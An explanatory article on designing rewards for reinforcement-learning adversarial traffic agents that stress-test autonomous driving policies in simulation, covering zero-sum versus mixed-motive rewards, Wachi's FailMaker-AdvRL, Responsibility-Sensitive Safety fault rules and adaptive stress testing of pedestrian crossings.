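# Adversarial traffic agents for testing autonomous driving in simulation: designing rewards that are not zero-sum

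## Adversarial traffic agents and the problem with zero-sum rewards

An adversarial traffic agent is a simulated car or pedestrian that engineers train to make a self-driving car fail a test. The self-driving car's own software drives it in a simulator, which supplies the road, the physics and the rest of the traffic. Engineers use these agents to find weaknesses in the software before it is used on public roads. The difficulty is choosing what to reward the agent for during training. If it earns points only when the self-driving car crashes, it usually learns to drive straight into that car, and engineers learn little about the software they are testing. Since 2019, several groups have tried other rewards, under which the agent can lose points too.

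The driving software under test is the *tested policy*, and the car it controls is the *tested car*. An *attacker* is a road user trained to make the tested policy fail. *Background traffic* consists of simulated road users that are not trained to attack. In *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi (2019) uses terms from video games, calling the tested car the player and any other road user a non-player character, or non-player agent.

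### Why developers test driving policies in simulation

Dangerous moments are rare on real roads, so a test fleet has to drive enormous distances before its safety record is statistically meaningful. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason closed-loop simulation has become central to safety validation. In *closed-loop* simulation, the tested car and the other road users react to one another at every step. If the tested car brakes late, for example, the car behind has to respond. In a replayed recording, the other cars follow their recorded paths even when the tested car is in the way.

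Ordinary simulated traffic is fairly tame. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) names SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA as popular simulators that typically replay recorded trajectories or move the other cars by simple rules. One such rule, the Intelligent Driver Model, governs how a car follows the one in front. Such rules capture aggregate traffic but are poor at reproducing how much individual drivers differ and adapt.

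Traffic without an attacker seldom challenges a competent driving policy. In *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2020) ran a policy through a million episodes on a simulated three-lane highway. With traffic set at ten cars and no attacker, the tested car was responsible for 51 crashes, or about one in every 20,000 episodes.

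An adversarial agent provokes crashes sooner than ordinary simulated traffic would, but those crashes are not a representative sample of ordinary driving. If it defeats the tested car in half of all episodes, we still can't infer how often the car would crash on a normal commute. Rahmani and colleagues list this gap between finding failures and estimating risk among the limits of adversarial search. They also list a trade-off between a scenario's criticality and its validity, and the tendency of adversaries to drift towards implausible scenarios. How far an adversary drifts depends largely on its reward.

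### How reinforcement learning trains an attacker

Reinforcement learning is a method of learning by trial and error. At each step the learning agent receives a description of the situation, the *state*, and picks an *action*. The simulator works out what happens next and returns a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, usually a neural network. An *episode* is one run of the simulation, from the starting positions until a crash, an arrival or a time limit. Over many episodes the training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of

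r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In the highway simulator of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker's state consists of 24 numbers, including the relative positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and the tested car's current action. Each car has twelve actions, which combine a speed choice (keep speed, accelerate, brake or brake hard) with a lane choice (stay, move left or move right). A step lasts one second, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. The attacker trained for 100,000 episodes with a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward ten seconds away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

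The attacker learns by trial and error which actions increase its total reward, so engineers don't have to script a crash. But any restraint they want from it has to come from the reward or from limits on what it can do.

### Three rewards for an attacker

The standard model for a simulation with more than one agent is a *Markov game*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function and one reward function per agent. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the actions all the agents take. Each agent tries to maximise its own discounted sum of rewards. The definition does not specify how the agents' rewards relate to each other, and attacker designs differ mainly in this relationship.

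A *zero-sum reward* gives the attacker exactly the negative of the tested policy's reward:

r(attacker) = −r(tested)

An *attack-only reward* gives the attacker a fixed amount when the tested policy fails and does not penalize the attacker for crashing or driving badly. This reward is zero-sum only if the tested policy's reward consists solely of a penalty for failing, which is rare because driving rewards usually also include speed and comfort. Published *adversarial policies* are often trained with rewards that are close to attack-only. For instance, *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses an adversary reward that puts less weight on reaching a destination and encourages collisions and driving off the road.

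A *mixed-motive reward* pays for the tested policy's failure and adds an interest of the attacker's own. Wachi writes it as

r(attacker) = r(personal) + α · r(adversarial)

where the personal part might reward arriving safely and early, and α sets the weight of the attack. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, start from the zero-sum reward and add a term to it, −r(tested) + r(cooperative). Their adversary is a disturbance to the car's steering and acceleration, not another road user, and the cooperative term is a bonus for keeping the disturbance small.

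An attacker can be given interests of its own without being directly penalised for crashing. *Zero-shot Transfer Learning of Driving Policy via Socially Adversarial Traffic Flow* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier attackers' rewards as −R₁ + αRᵢ, where R₁ is the tested car's reward and Rᵢ is the attacker's own. In the paper's version, Rᵢ rewards fast driving and penalises leaving the road, but deliberately omits the penalty for collisions.

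Game theorists call a game *general-sum* when the players' rewards need not cancel. The term covers mixed-motive rewards and most attack-only rewards. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls its design general-sum because the adversary is rewarded only for collisions, not for the driver's losses in general. This reward includes no penalty for the adversary. Readers of this literature therefore have to check the reward formula before assuming that a "general-sum" adversary will show any self-restraint.

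### Why a crash does not fit a zero-sum game

A zero-sum reward cannot represent a collision that is bad for both drivers. Suppose two cars approach a junction, and each driver receives 0 if both get through and −1 if they collide. The rewards for the collision add up to −2, but in a zero-sum game they must add up to 0 in every outcome. Rescaling the rewards does not help, because both drivers prefer getting through, and in a zero-sum game an outcome that is better for one side is worse for the other. To make the game zero-sum, the attacking car would have to receive +1 for the collision, which ignores the damage to that car.

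Zhang and colleagues describe attackers that, predictably, rush into the opposite lane and hit the tested car, ignoring traffic rules that the tested car obeys. Wachi found that an attacker trained only to attack crashed in 98% of test episodes in a driving simulator, as did the tested car. If several cars set out to hit another one, they will succeed, and its developers will have nothing to fix.

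A strictly zero-sum attacker can also get in the tested car's way. Fan and colleagues argue that because a driving reward covers efficiency and comfort as well as safety, an adversary that receives the negative of that reward may make the drive slower or less comfortable instead of causing collisions. Their adversary falsifies what the tested car perceives rather than driving a vehicle, but their argument concerns only the reward, so it also applies to adversarial traffic agents.

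In the 2020 highway simulator, the tested car receives at each step without a crash the average of three terms, for following distance, lane position and speed, each between −1 and 0. A collision gives −2 and ends the episode. In a zero-sum version, the attacker would receive the exact negative of this reward, though the real attacker in that work did not. Crashing into the tested car at once would then give the attacker 2. Holding the car far below its desired speed would give up to 1/3 per step from the speed term alone, which at a discount factor of 0.9 adds up to (1/3)/(1 − 0.9), or about 3.3, over a long episode. Blocking would therefore earn more than crashing, provided that the attacker could keep the tested car boxed in, which on three lanes might take help from other traffic. A large enough crash penalty would reverse this order, so the attacker's best strategy depends on a weight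 that the designers of the tested policy chose for quite different reasons.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar in 2023. They gave background cars a zero-sum reward but let the adversary control only what each car believed about how selfish or considerate the tested car was. The cars' driving skills stayed fixed. At an intersection, cars ahead of the tested car grouped together so that it could not get past, and one of them cut in and forced it to stop. At a bottleneck, a car slowed down and occupied the lane the tested car was about to enter. In a merging scenario, the same set-up ended in a collision. These are a few illustrated cases, and the fixed driving skills ruled out cruder attacks, so it remains unclear how often an unrestricted zero-sum attacker would obstruct the tested car.

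### A worked example: ramming, luring or staying away

A small calculation shows what changes when the attacker is penalized for its own crashes. Suppose the attacker receives a reward A when the tested car fails and a penalty C when the attacker itself crashes. The attacker can choose among three behaviors.

- It can ram the tested car. Both cars crash for certain, and the attacker gets A − C.
- It can lure the tested car into a mistake, for example by closing a gap at an awkward moment. The tested car then fails with probability q and the attacker crashes with probability s, which pays qA − sC on average.
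- It can stay away and get 0.

Luring beats staying away when qA − sC > 0, that is, when C/A < q/s. It beats ramming when qA − sC > A − C. Collecting the terms gives (1 − s)C > (1 − q)A, so C/A > (1 − q)/(1 − s). Luring is the best choice only when both conditions hold:

(1 − q)/(1 − s) < C/A < q/s

This range is non-empty only if its lower end is below its upper end. Multiplying out gives s(1 − q) < q(1 − s), which simplifies to s < q, so the lure has to endanger the tested car more than it endangers the attacker.

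If a lure works one time in five (q = 0.2) and makes the attacker crash one time in fifty (s = 0.02), the range runs from 0.8/0.98 ≈ 0.82 to 0.2/0.02 = 10. The table gives the payoffs, in units of A, for a few values of C/A.

| C/A | Ramming | Luring | Staying away | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | ramming |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0 | ramming |
| 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | luring |
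| 5 | −4 | 0.10 | 0 | luring |
| 12 | −11 | −0.04 | 0 | staying away |

The top row shows the attack-only reward. With C at zero, ramming has a higher expected reward than luring for every q below 1. When C is below 0.82, the penalty is too small to make luring the better choice, and when C is above 10, it is so large that the attacker becomes harmless background traffic. Real ramming sometimes misses, but a 98% success rate only moves the lower limit from 0.82 to 0.81.

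The upper limit is more fragile because it depends on how good the tested policy is. If developers improve the policy until the same lure works only one time in twenty (q = 0.05), the range shrinks to between 0.97 and 2.5. A penalty of five times A, which produced a useful attacker before, now produces one that keeps its distance, and an engineer who sees no crashes may conclude that the tested car has become safe. If q falls to 0.02, no penalty works.

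The condition s < q also affects what should count as a failure. A collision between the tested car and the attacker counts toward both probabilities. If only such collisions are rewarded, q can never exceed s, and no choice of C makes luring the best option. The designer can avoid this by also rewarding failures that leave the attacker unharmed. Wachi shows an example in which the tested car hits a rock while the attacker touches nothing. Alternatively, the designer can penalize the attacker only for crashes it caused. Then s counts only those crashes, and the attacker receives no penalty when the tested car causes a collision.

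The calculations above identify the behaviour with the highest reward, but training may still fail to find it. Almost any clumsy approach to the tested car eventually ends in a collision, so an attacker discovers ramming early. A lure is rewarded only once the attacker can carry it out fairly well, and Wachi notes that when the tested policy rarely fails, the attacker rarely receives the reward it should learn from.

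### When the tested policy is frozen

In most tests only the attacker learns, although the terms "zero-sum game" and "general-sum game" suggest that the attacker and the tested car are trying to outwit each other. Developers usually freeze the tested policy before training the attacker, so it follows the same fixed rule in every episode. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) observe in *Adversarial Policies* that freezing a model after validation is standard practice in safety-critical systems, because retraining might introduce new faults.

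Freezing the tested policy greatly simplifies the mathematics. In the Markov game, the next state depends on what both agents do. If the tested policy is fixed, its action depends only on the state and some fixed randomness, so we can fold it into the transition function. This leaves a single-agent learning problem in which the tested car is part of the environment, like a traffic light with a complicated controller. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm applies. The attacker looks for its best response to one particular opponent, which is all the worked example above required.

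"Zero-sum" then describes only the attacker's reward formula. A tested policy that consists of hand-written rules has no reward to negate, so one has to be invented before the term can apply even in this sense. Wachi notes that often the only thing one can know about rule-based driving software is whether it failed.

Game theory becomes relevant when the tested policy also learns, because each side's progress then changes the problem the other is solving. Training may or may not reach an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. The choice of reward now also affects what the driving policy learns. Ma and colleagues observed that a zero-sum adversary could become predictable, always applying the largest disturbance allowed, and that the driving policy then overfitted to this and coped poorly with other disturbances.

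Much of the early interest in attacking a frozen policy came from work by Gleave and colleagues, who used simulated wrestling and football instead of cars. In one game, a humanoid robot has to run past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. An adversary trained against the frozen runner won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and seeing it disrupted the runner's policy. A runner that could not see the adversary's position won 99% of its games. Gleave and colleagues deliberately kept to zero-sum games, and they described driving as a collaborative game, in which even an optimal policy may be exploitable. Ramming is a good example, since a car can drive faultlessly and still be unable to escape someone determined to hit it.

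### What "realistic" can mean

Papers on attackers nearly always promise realistic behaviour, but they define it differently. Wachi considers behaviour unnatural when the attacker sacrifices its own interests, so a realistic attacker is *self-preserving*. For Zhang and colleagues, a realistic highway attacker is *not at fault*: it earns a positive reward only if the tested car is responsible for the crash under traffic rules based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of proper driving. An attacker can easily meet one of these standards without meeting the other. A driver who swerves across two lanes and forces the tested car into the crash barrier, but escapes unharmed, is self-preserving and at fault. In most of the crashes that Zhang and colleagues recorded as the tested car's fault with an attacker present, the tested car collided with the attacker, which was therefore blameless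 but had not preserved itself.

Behaviour is *probable* if human drivers show it with some frequency. *SaFeR* (2026), a method for generating test scenarios, limits its attacks to behaviour that a learned model of human-like driving rates as likely. Likelihood has little to do with blame, since people tailgate and cut in every day. A likely event can also be an unfair test, because pedestrians often step out from between parked vans, and sometimes no driver could stop in time.

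Because of that last case, Xiao and colleagues ask whether a crash was *avoidable*. They argue that a plain collision count mixes failures of the driving system with crashes that no reasonable driver could have avoided. They attribute a crash to the tested system only if a computed reference driver, careful and competent but not superhuman, would have avoided it in the same situation. *SaFeR* also excludes inevitable collisions, but its standard is looser because it only requires the scenario to be solvable in theory, given what the car can physically do. A scenario can meet that standard if a perfect controller could barely steer through a gap, even though an ordinary careful driver would have crashed there.

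## FailMaker-AdvRL: an attacker with its own driving goal

FailMaker-AdvRL trains each attacker to pursue its own driving goal as well as to make the tested car fail. Wachi developed the method at IBM Research, and the 98% crash rate mentioned earlier for attack-only training comes from the 2019 paper on it. The reward has only two parts, and the experiments include versions with some components removed, so we can see roughly what each component does.

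Wachi designed the method for driving software that follows fixed rules, such as stopping at a red signal. According to the paper, most software in practical applications was still of this kind, because engineers can explain rules and keep them compatible with older versions. In slides for a talk on the paper, Wachi compares the attacker to an astronaut in a training exercise who misbehaves on purpose, for example by pretending to be sick, to test a crewmate.

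### The two parts of the reward

At time step t, attacker i receives the mixed-motive reward introduced earlier, written here for a single step:

rᵢ(t) = pᵢ(t) + α · fᵢ(t)

where pᵢ is the personal part, fᵢ is the adversarial part and α is again the weight of the attack. The adversarial reward is zero throughout any episode in which the tested car succeeds. If the tested car fails, the training program works out fᵢ for each attacker and each time step after the episode has ended.

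The personal reward differs between the paper's two experiments. In the simpler one, set in a two-dimensional world, the tested agent takes the shortest path to a goal and keeps its distance from any attacker that comes close. Each attacker also has a goal position and earns more personal reward when it stays near it. It loses personal reward for arriving late or for colliding with a wall or another agent.

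The second experiment uses AirSim, a 3D simulator that Microsoft no longer develops. The personal reward depends on the attacker's speed and its distance from a reference path, which encourages it to keep to the middle of the road and arrive quickly. Wachi lists no separate penalty for collisions in this experiment, so a crash lowers the attacker's personal reward only if it slows the attacker down or knocks it off its path. In the talk slides, Wachi says that the personal reward should also discourage unrealistic traffic violations, but neither experiment's personal reward has a term for traffic rules.

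The paper does not report α in the main text or the appendix. This omission is serious because, as the worked example in the previous section showed, the attacker's best strategy depends on the ratio between what it loses by crashing and what it gains from the tested car's failure. Here the main attacker gains α per failed episode and loses whatever personal reward it would have earned without the crash. Nobody can calculate the ratio without α and the scale of the personal reward. Wachi also does not test several values of α to see how sensitive the results are. The loss probably also varies within an episode. If the attacker collects personal reward step by step, it loses far more by crashing near the start of the route than near the end, when it has little left to earn.

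### The learning algorithm

The attackers learn with *multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient* (MADDPG), an algorithm for training several agents at once that Lowe, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017). Each agent has two neural networks. The *actor* is the agent's policy. The *critic* estimates how much reward the agent will collect from then on if it takes a given action in a given situation. During training, the algorithm adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimated reward and corrects the critic using the rewards the agent actually receives.

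This arrangement causes problems when several agents learn together. A manoeuvre that worked early in training may fail later because another agent has changed its behaviour, and the cause can't be identified from one agent's observations and actions alone. MADDPG therefore gives each critic the observations and actions of all the agents. When all the actions are included, what happens next doesn't depend on the policies that chose them, so old experience remains usable after those policies change.

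In symbols, the critic of agent i is a function Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N), where x contains all the agents' observations and a₁ to a_N are their actions. Training moves its output towards the target

y = rᵢ + γQᵢ′(x′, a₁′, …, a_N′)

Here x′ is the next situation, and a₁′ to a_N′ are the actions the agents' policies would choose there. Qᵢ′ is a copy of the critic that changes slowly to keep the target stable. The target is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of future rewards.

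The critics are needed only during training; afterwards, each actor acts on its own observations. Because each agent has a separate critic, agents can have different or even conflicting rewards. FailMaker-AdvRL needs this because every attacker has a personal reward.

Lowe and colleagues use a game to show how hard coordination can be. N agents each choose one of two actions and receive a reward only if all choose the same one. If each agent learns from its own action and a single sample of the reward, the probability that the learning step points in the right direction falls in proportion to 0.5ᴺ. In one experiment, a "speaker" had to tell a "listener" which of three landmarks to approach. The listener reached the right one 84.0% of the time with MADDPG, while several standard single-agent algorithms failed to learn the task. MADDPG's main drawback is that the critic's input grows with every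 agent added.

Wachi also gives each critic the tested car's observations and actions, which he considers a reasonable assumption because the people running the test also develop the driving rules. With a single attacker, most of the multi-agent machinery is of little use, because the tested policy is frozen and so is part of the environment. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes MADDPG as no longer widely used, although later algorithms have adopted its shared-information critic extensively.

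### Finding out which attackers contributed

When three attackers surround a car and it crashes, one of them may have caused the crash while the other two only drove nearby. If all three receive the adversarial reward, two of them learn from a crash they did not cause. Determining how much each agent contributed to a shared outcome is called *credit assignment*. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) names QMIX and COMA as algorithms that address it explicitly. Wachi notes that most existing methods assume that every agent learns, which is not true of a rule-based tested car.

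His solution is to run the failed episode again with some of the attackers removed. Suppose the tested car failed with attackers A, B and C. The program re-runs the simulation with A alone, then B alone, then C alone. If the tested car still fails with A as the only attacker, A is a *class 1 contributor*. The program then tries the remaining attackers in pairs, here B with C, and if the car fails again, both are *class 2 contributors*. This continues with larger groups up to a maximum size K. Attackers that belong to no class get no adversarial reward for the episode.

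The number of re-runs grows quickly with the number of attackers. With three attackers and K = 2, each failed episode needs at most six re-runs. With ten attackers, testing all singles and pairs takes up to 55, and adding groups of three raises this to 175. Wachi recommends keeping K small, on the grounds that traffic accidents usually arise from the interaction of a few cars.

FailMaker-AdvRL does not re-run the scenario without attackers to check whether the tested car would crash anyway. If the car would crash on an empty road, it also crashes in every re-run with a single attacker, so every attacker counts as a class 1 contributor. This may matter most early in training, when the attackers have not yet learned how to cause failures. It is also unclear from the paper whether the remaining attackers in a re-run repeat their recorded actions or respond to the changed traffic, which could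 affect whether an attacker counts as a contributor.

### Spreading the reward over time

A failure gives the attackers only one piece of information at the end of an episode, but the manoeuvre that caused it may have come much earlier. With the discount factor of 0.95 used in the paper, a reward 50 steps away is worth only about 8% of its full value to the attacker. Wachi therefore distributes the adversarial reward over the whole episode, giving more of it to steps at which the attacker was close to the tested car. Closeness at step t is

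gᵢ(t) = exp(−β · distance between attacker i and the tested car)

where β is a positive number that determines how quickly the value falls with distance. The program looks at the lowest class that has any members and picks the attacker in it that came closest to the tested car. This main contributor receives a total adversarial reward of 1, divided in proportion to closeness:

f(t) = g(t) / (sum of g over all steps)

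Suppose an episode lasts four steps and β is 2, the value in the two-dimensional experiment. If the main contributor approaches the tested car from a distance of 3 to 0.5, it receives these shares.

| Step | Distance | g | Share of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.002 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.018 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.135 | 25.8% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.368 | 70.2% |

For any other contributor, the paper's formula simplifies to that contributor's closeness at each step, divided by the main contributor's summed closeness and multiplied by a weight w(k) that depends on the contributor's class k. In the two-dimensional experiment, w(k) = 0.9ᵏ⁻¹, so the weight is 1 for class 1 and 0.9 for class 2. A second class 1 contributor that stayed at a distance of 1.5 throughout the example would receive about 0.38 in total. Wachi found that the attackers start to obstruct one another if w is too small.

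The main contributor's shares always add up to 1, so it earns no more in total by crowding the tested car than by keeping a little further away. But closeness is a crude measure of how much an action contributed to the failure. If an attacker brakes sharply far ahead and sets off a chain of reactions, it gets little reward for the braking and much more for whatever it was doing when the tested car caught up with it. Wachi suggests that the formula could instead use standard safety measures such as time-to-collision, the time until two cars would hit each other if neither changed course or speed.

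### Sampling failed and successful episodes separately

MADDPG stores past experience in a *replay buffer* and learns from random batches of it. If the tested car rarely fails, almost all the stored experience comes from episodes in which nothing useful happened. In the two-dimensional experiment, the tested agent failed in 2.4% of test episodes when the only other agent had no adversarial motive. At that rate, a batch of 1,024 episodes would include only about 25 failures.

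FailMaker-AdvRL stores the tested car's successful and failed episodes in separate buffers and draws a set proportion of each batch from each buffer. For the first 2,500 episodes of the two-dimensional experiment, half of each batch came from the failure buffer, and after that three quarters did. Wachi found these proportions by trial and error.

Oversampling failures has a side effect that the paper does not discuss. Two episodes can pass through the same situation and end differently, and the attacker receives adversarial reward for that situation only in the one that ends in failure. Oversampling the failed episode therefore makes the critic overestimate how often a manoeuvre leads to failure. This bias may help while failures are rare, because it keeps the attacker trying promising manoeuvres.

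### Results in AirSim

The driving experiment used a coastal road with two lanes in the same direction. Wachi tested each kind of attacker over 1,000 episodes and counted how often the tested car and the attacker failed. The table shows the results with one attacker.

| Attacker's training | Tested car fails | Attacker fails |
|---|---|---|
| Personal reward only | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Adversarial reward only | 98.0% | 98.0% |
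| Mixed reward, no additions | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Mixed reward, separate sampling | 8.1% | 2.6% |
| Mixed reward, spreading over time | 42.3% | 1.8% |
| Mixed reward, spreading and contributor search | 65.6% | 2.0% |
| Full method | 78.1% | 2.8% |

The mixed reward kept the attackers from failing often themselves. Every attacker trained with the personal reward included failed in less than 3% of episodes, about as often as a non-adversarial car. But the mixed reward on its own produced only a weak attacker. The tested car failed in 54 out of 1,000 episodes, compared with 34 when the other car was non-adversarial.

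Most of the attacker's success came from credit assignment. Spreading the reward over time raised the tested car's failure rate from 5.4% to 42.3%, and the search for contributors raised it to 65.6%. Separate sampling added 12.5 percentage points on top of these two, but only 2.7 points when used alone. A plausible explanation is that replaying failures more often helps little when the reward arrives all at once at the end, because a single final reward doesn't show which of the attacker's actions mattered.

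The gain from the contributor search is puzzling, because this experiment had only one attacker. The only possible re-run therefore contains the same cars as the original episode. If the simulator reproduced the episode faithfully, the search would always identify the same attacker and change nothing. Yet the failure rate rose by 23 points in AirSim, and from 60.8% to 79.6% in the two-dimensional experiment. Perhaps the re-runs were not exact copies, in which case the search would have filtered out failures that happened by chance. Differences between training runs could also explain the gain. Wachi does not comment on it.

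With two attackers, the full method made the tested car fail in 84.5% of episodes, while the attackers failed in 3.2% and 3.4%. A single attacker made the tested car fail in 78.1% of episodes, and the slight increase is not evidence that the two attackers learned to work together. In the two-dimensional experiment, the tested car failed in 95.6% of episodes with one attacker and 99.2% with three, and no attacker failed in more than 1.4%.

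### The car that hit a rock

Wachi illustrates the AirSim results with the rock collision mentioned earlier, in which the attacker touched nothing. According to the talk slides, the attacker was passing in the left lane at the time.

The tested car's rules suggest how this could happen. The car follows its path, and when another car comes closer than a set threshold, it moves to keep its distance from the nearest one. Wachi mentions no rule that checks for rocks or other fixed objects before the car moves away. An attacker that passes closely on the left could therefore make the car swerve right, and the car would leave the road if there was not enough space. A test should find this sort of fault, because a developer can fix it by making the car check where it is going before it swerves.

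The table suggests that such failures were typical. A collision between the tested car and the only attacker should count as a failure for both. The attacker failed in at most 28 of the 1,000 episodes, so at least 753 of the tested car's 781 failures involved no contact between the two. In the two-dimensional experiment, where a failure meant hitting a wall or another agent, at least 946 of 956 failures must have been collisions with a wall. In terms of the worked example, the attackers had found a lure that endangered the tested car far more than themselves.

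Some of the AirSim failures counted in the 78.1% may have been late arrivals rather than crashes. In the paper, the attackers aim to make the tested car have an accident or arrive very late, whereas Wachi defines failure in the talk slides as a collision with another car or an object. The paper doesn't specify how late counts as "very late" or report crashes and late arrivals separately. However, an attacker that held up the tested car would usually lose some of its own reward for speed.

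### How far the evidence goes

The tested policy was very simple. It used a standard feedback controller to follow a path a human had demonstrated, plus the rule about keeping its distance. The scene had no pedestrians or traffic signs, and every car knew the true state of the others, so there were no perception errors. An attacker that defeats this policy in 78% of episodes may succeed much less often against software that plans several seconds ahead. Wachi lists testing more sophisticated algorithms as future work.

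All the cars also shared the same reference path, so the attacker's personal reward drew it close to the tested car even before it had learned to attack. On a road network where the attacker had its own destination, it might have to give up much more personal reward to get near the tested car. A personal driving goal could then prevent many useful attacks. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2021) raise this objection to the design in *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward*.

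The paper reports a single figure for each setting, without error bars or the number of training runs. Testing over 1,000 episodes measures one trained attacker's failure rate to within about three percentage points, but training again with a different random seed might produce a better or worse attacker. Lowe and colleagues used three or ten seeds, depending on the task. The jump from 5.4% to 78.1% is probably too large to be luck, but the smaller steps in the ablation are less certain. The paper also reports no experiment in which the developer repairs the tested policy and trains a new attacker against it, although the talk slides describe improving the tested algorithm as the ultimate goal.

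The argument is weakest in how it measures natural behaviour. Wachi's own standard is how much personal reward the attackers lose, but the results table shows only how often they failed. An attacker could drive far from its path or slow down suddenly without failing. A low failure rate also does not show that the attacker was blameless in the crashes it provoked.

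## Paying only for crashes that are the tested car's fault

An attacker can cause a crash by driving badly and still avoid damage itself, so penalising its own crashes does not make the test fair. Designers can instead reward the attacker only for *at-fault crashes*, meaning those for which the tested car is responsible under a stated rule. Two research groups tried this in 2019 and 2020. Both took their rule from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances and proper responses that the company Mobileye proposed in 2017.

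### How Responsibility-Sensitive Safety assigns blame

RSS does not require a car to avoid every crash, because no car could. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) give the example of a car surrounded by others on a busy highway, where one of them can hit it whatever it does. They require only that a car never cause a crash and that it make up for reasonable mistakes by others. This follows the duty of care in tort law, which they turn into five rules. A driver should not hit anyone from behind, should not cut in recklessly, should treat right of way as something others give, should be careful where visibility is poor, and should avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another.

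The first rule becomes a formula for following distance. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating, and the rear car then brakes late and less hard. The smallest gap that still prevents a collision is

d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time it accelerates by at most a, and afterwards it brakes by at least b_min. The front car brakes by at most b_max. The first three terms add up to the distance in which the rear car stops, and the last term is the distance in which the front car stops.

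Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is one second, and a, b_min and b_max are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². Then

d = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m

which the rear car covers in 2.8 seconds. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* presents the formula as a precise version of the rule of thumb that new drivers learn, to stay two to three seconds behind the car in front.

A similar formula gives the safe sideways distance. A situation is *dangerous* only when both distances are too small. Each car must then make a *proper response*, which depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a car closes in on another in the same lane, it may accelerate by up to a during the response time, but must then brake by at least b_min until the gap is safe again. The front car may brake no harder than b_max. If the cars are in neighbouring lanes and one drifts towards the other, the drifting car must stop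 moving sideways.

A car that does not make its proper response is responsible for the crash, and if neither car does, both are. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* works through common crash types from the US road safety agency, including the cut-in. Suppose an attacker, at the speeds above, starts moving into the tested car's lane from the next lane, 20 m ahead. The lengthwise gap was already below 56.5 m, so the danger begins when the sideways distance becomes unsafe, and the attacker has to stop moving sideways. If it keeps going and the tested car hits it from behind, the attacker is responsible, although the tested car should still try to avoid the crash. If the attacker instead changes lanes 60 m ahead and brakes later, the tested car has room to respond and is responsible for hitting it.

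Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all cars respond properly, none collide. A crash can happen only after a dangerous situation has begun, and the proper responses end every such situation safely. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that the following-distance rule prevents collisions, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine control decisions with continuous motion. Anyone designing an attacker can therefore treat every crash within the model's assumptions as having at least one responsible party.

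### Searching for the most probable failure

*Adaptive stress testing* is a search for the most probable way in which a system can fail. Researchers first used it on aircraft collision-avoidance software. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The attacker is a pedestrian, but the search algorithm also controls the errors in the tested car's sensors. At each step it picks six numbers per pedestrian, two for acceleration and four for errors in the measured position and velocity. The reward is

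- 0 when the episode ends in a collision;
- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance between car and pedestrian) when time runs out without one;
- −log(1 + M) at every other step.

M is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how many standard deviations the chosen action is from the expected one, across all six numbers at once. In the expected action, the pedestrian keeps walking at the same speed and in the same direction, and the sensors make no errors, so every swerve or false reading lowers the reward.

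The last part of the reward penalizes improbable actions. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. If each step's penalty is proportional to the negative log-probability of the action, the collision with the highest total reward is also the most probable one, as Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) explain in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*.

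The crossing experiment only approximates this. It models pedestrians with a normal distribution, so log-probability falls with the square of M. Ten actions with M = 1 are together more than 10¹⁹ times as probable as one action with M = 10 and nine with M = 0. Yet the total penalty is 6.9 for the ten slight deviations and 2.4 for the single extreme one, so the reward can be higher for one violent swerve than for a series of small ones.

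### Why pedestrians walked into the car

The tested policy was a version of the Intelligent Driver Model that treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as a car to follow and ignores anyone who has not yet stepped off the kerb. In one set-up, the pedestrian started 4 m from the middle of the car's lane and collided with the car just by continuing to walk. The most probable collision had a total penalty of only 1.7. Koren and colleagues blame the car, and the fix is to make it watch people beyond the kerb.

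When the pedestrian started 2 m from the middle of the lane, the search had to turn the pedestrian towards the car to produce a collision. In one result, the pedestrian nearly stops and then veers left into the car. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian in this set-up and in a third one with two pedestrians. They note that an engineer cannot learn from such collisions what to improve.

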